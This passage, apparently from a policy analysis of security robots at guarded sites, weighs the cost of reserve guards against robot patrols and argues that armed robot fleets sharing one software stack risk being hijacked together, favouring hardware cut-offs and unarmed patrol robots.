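| None | $2.67 million |
| Two | $1.41 million |
| Four | $0.15 million |
| Six | A loss of $1.11 million |

On these assumed figures, the robots pay for themselves only if the site needs no more than four reserve posts. Reserve guards cost the robot programme less if they also search vehicles or escort visitors, provided they can leave that work when a robot fails. The robots may make more financial sense at an army base than at a private plant, because the base already has soldiers who could patrol a fence for a day or two.

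The problem is worse if the robots replace armed responders. A captured gun counts twice, because the defenders lose it and the attackers gain it. If each gun counts as one person, a site with six responders and four remotely operated guns has ten defenders against six attackers. If the attackers took over all four guns, it would have six against ten. This is a crude count, but if the site must be able to win even then, it cannot use the guns as a reason to dismiss responders. The guns may still make the site safer when they work.

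No site keeps enough guards to defeat all its other guards. It relies on background checks, supervision and the unlikelihood that they will all turn traitor together. One objection is that a site therefore need not be able to defeat all its robots either. The comparison is fair for a single faulty robot, but not for a fleet with the same software, because one intruder may be able to take over every machine at once.

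A hardware cut-off that hackers cannot reach would remove most of the risk that they turn the guns against the site. The site would then have to plan only for losing the guns. But if one fault can disable them all, the remaining responders must be able to defeat the attackers without them, or the owner must have an equally effective replacement ready.

If a site had no armed guards of its own, as the June proposal would allow, there might be nobody with a gun to stop an armed robot until the police arrived. The owner would have to rely on cut-offs and barriers, which is a good reason not to arm the robot.

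Unarmed patrol robots are much easier to justify, because a slow robot that a closed gate can stop doesn't require an extra armed guard to defeat it. If the security plan treats the robots as an addition to the existing protection, the guards can switch off the whole fleet at the first sign of trouble, but the owner saves little on guards. Otherwise, the owner has to cover a robot's route whenever it is out of service.
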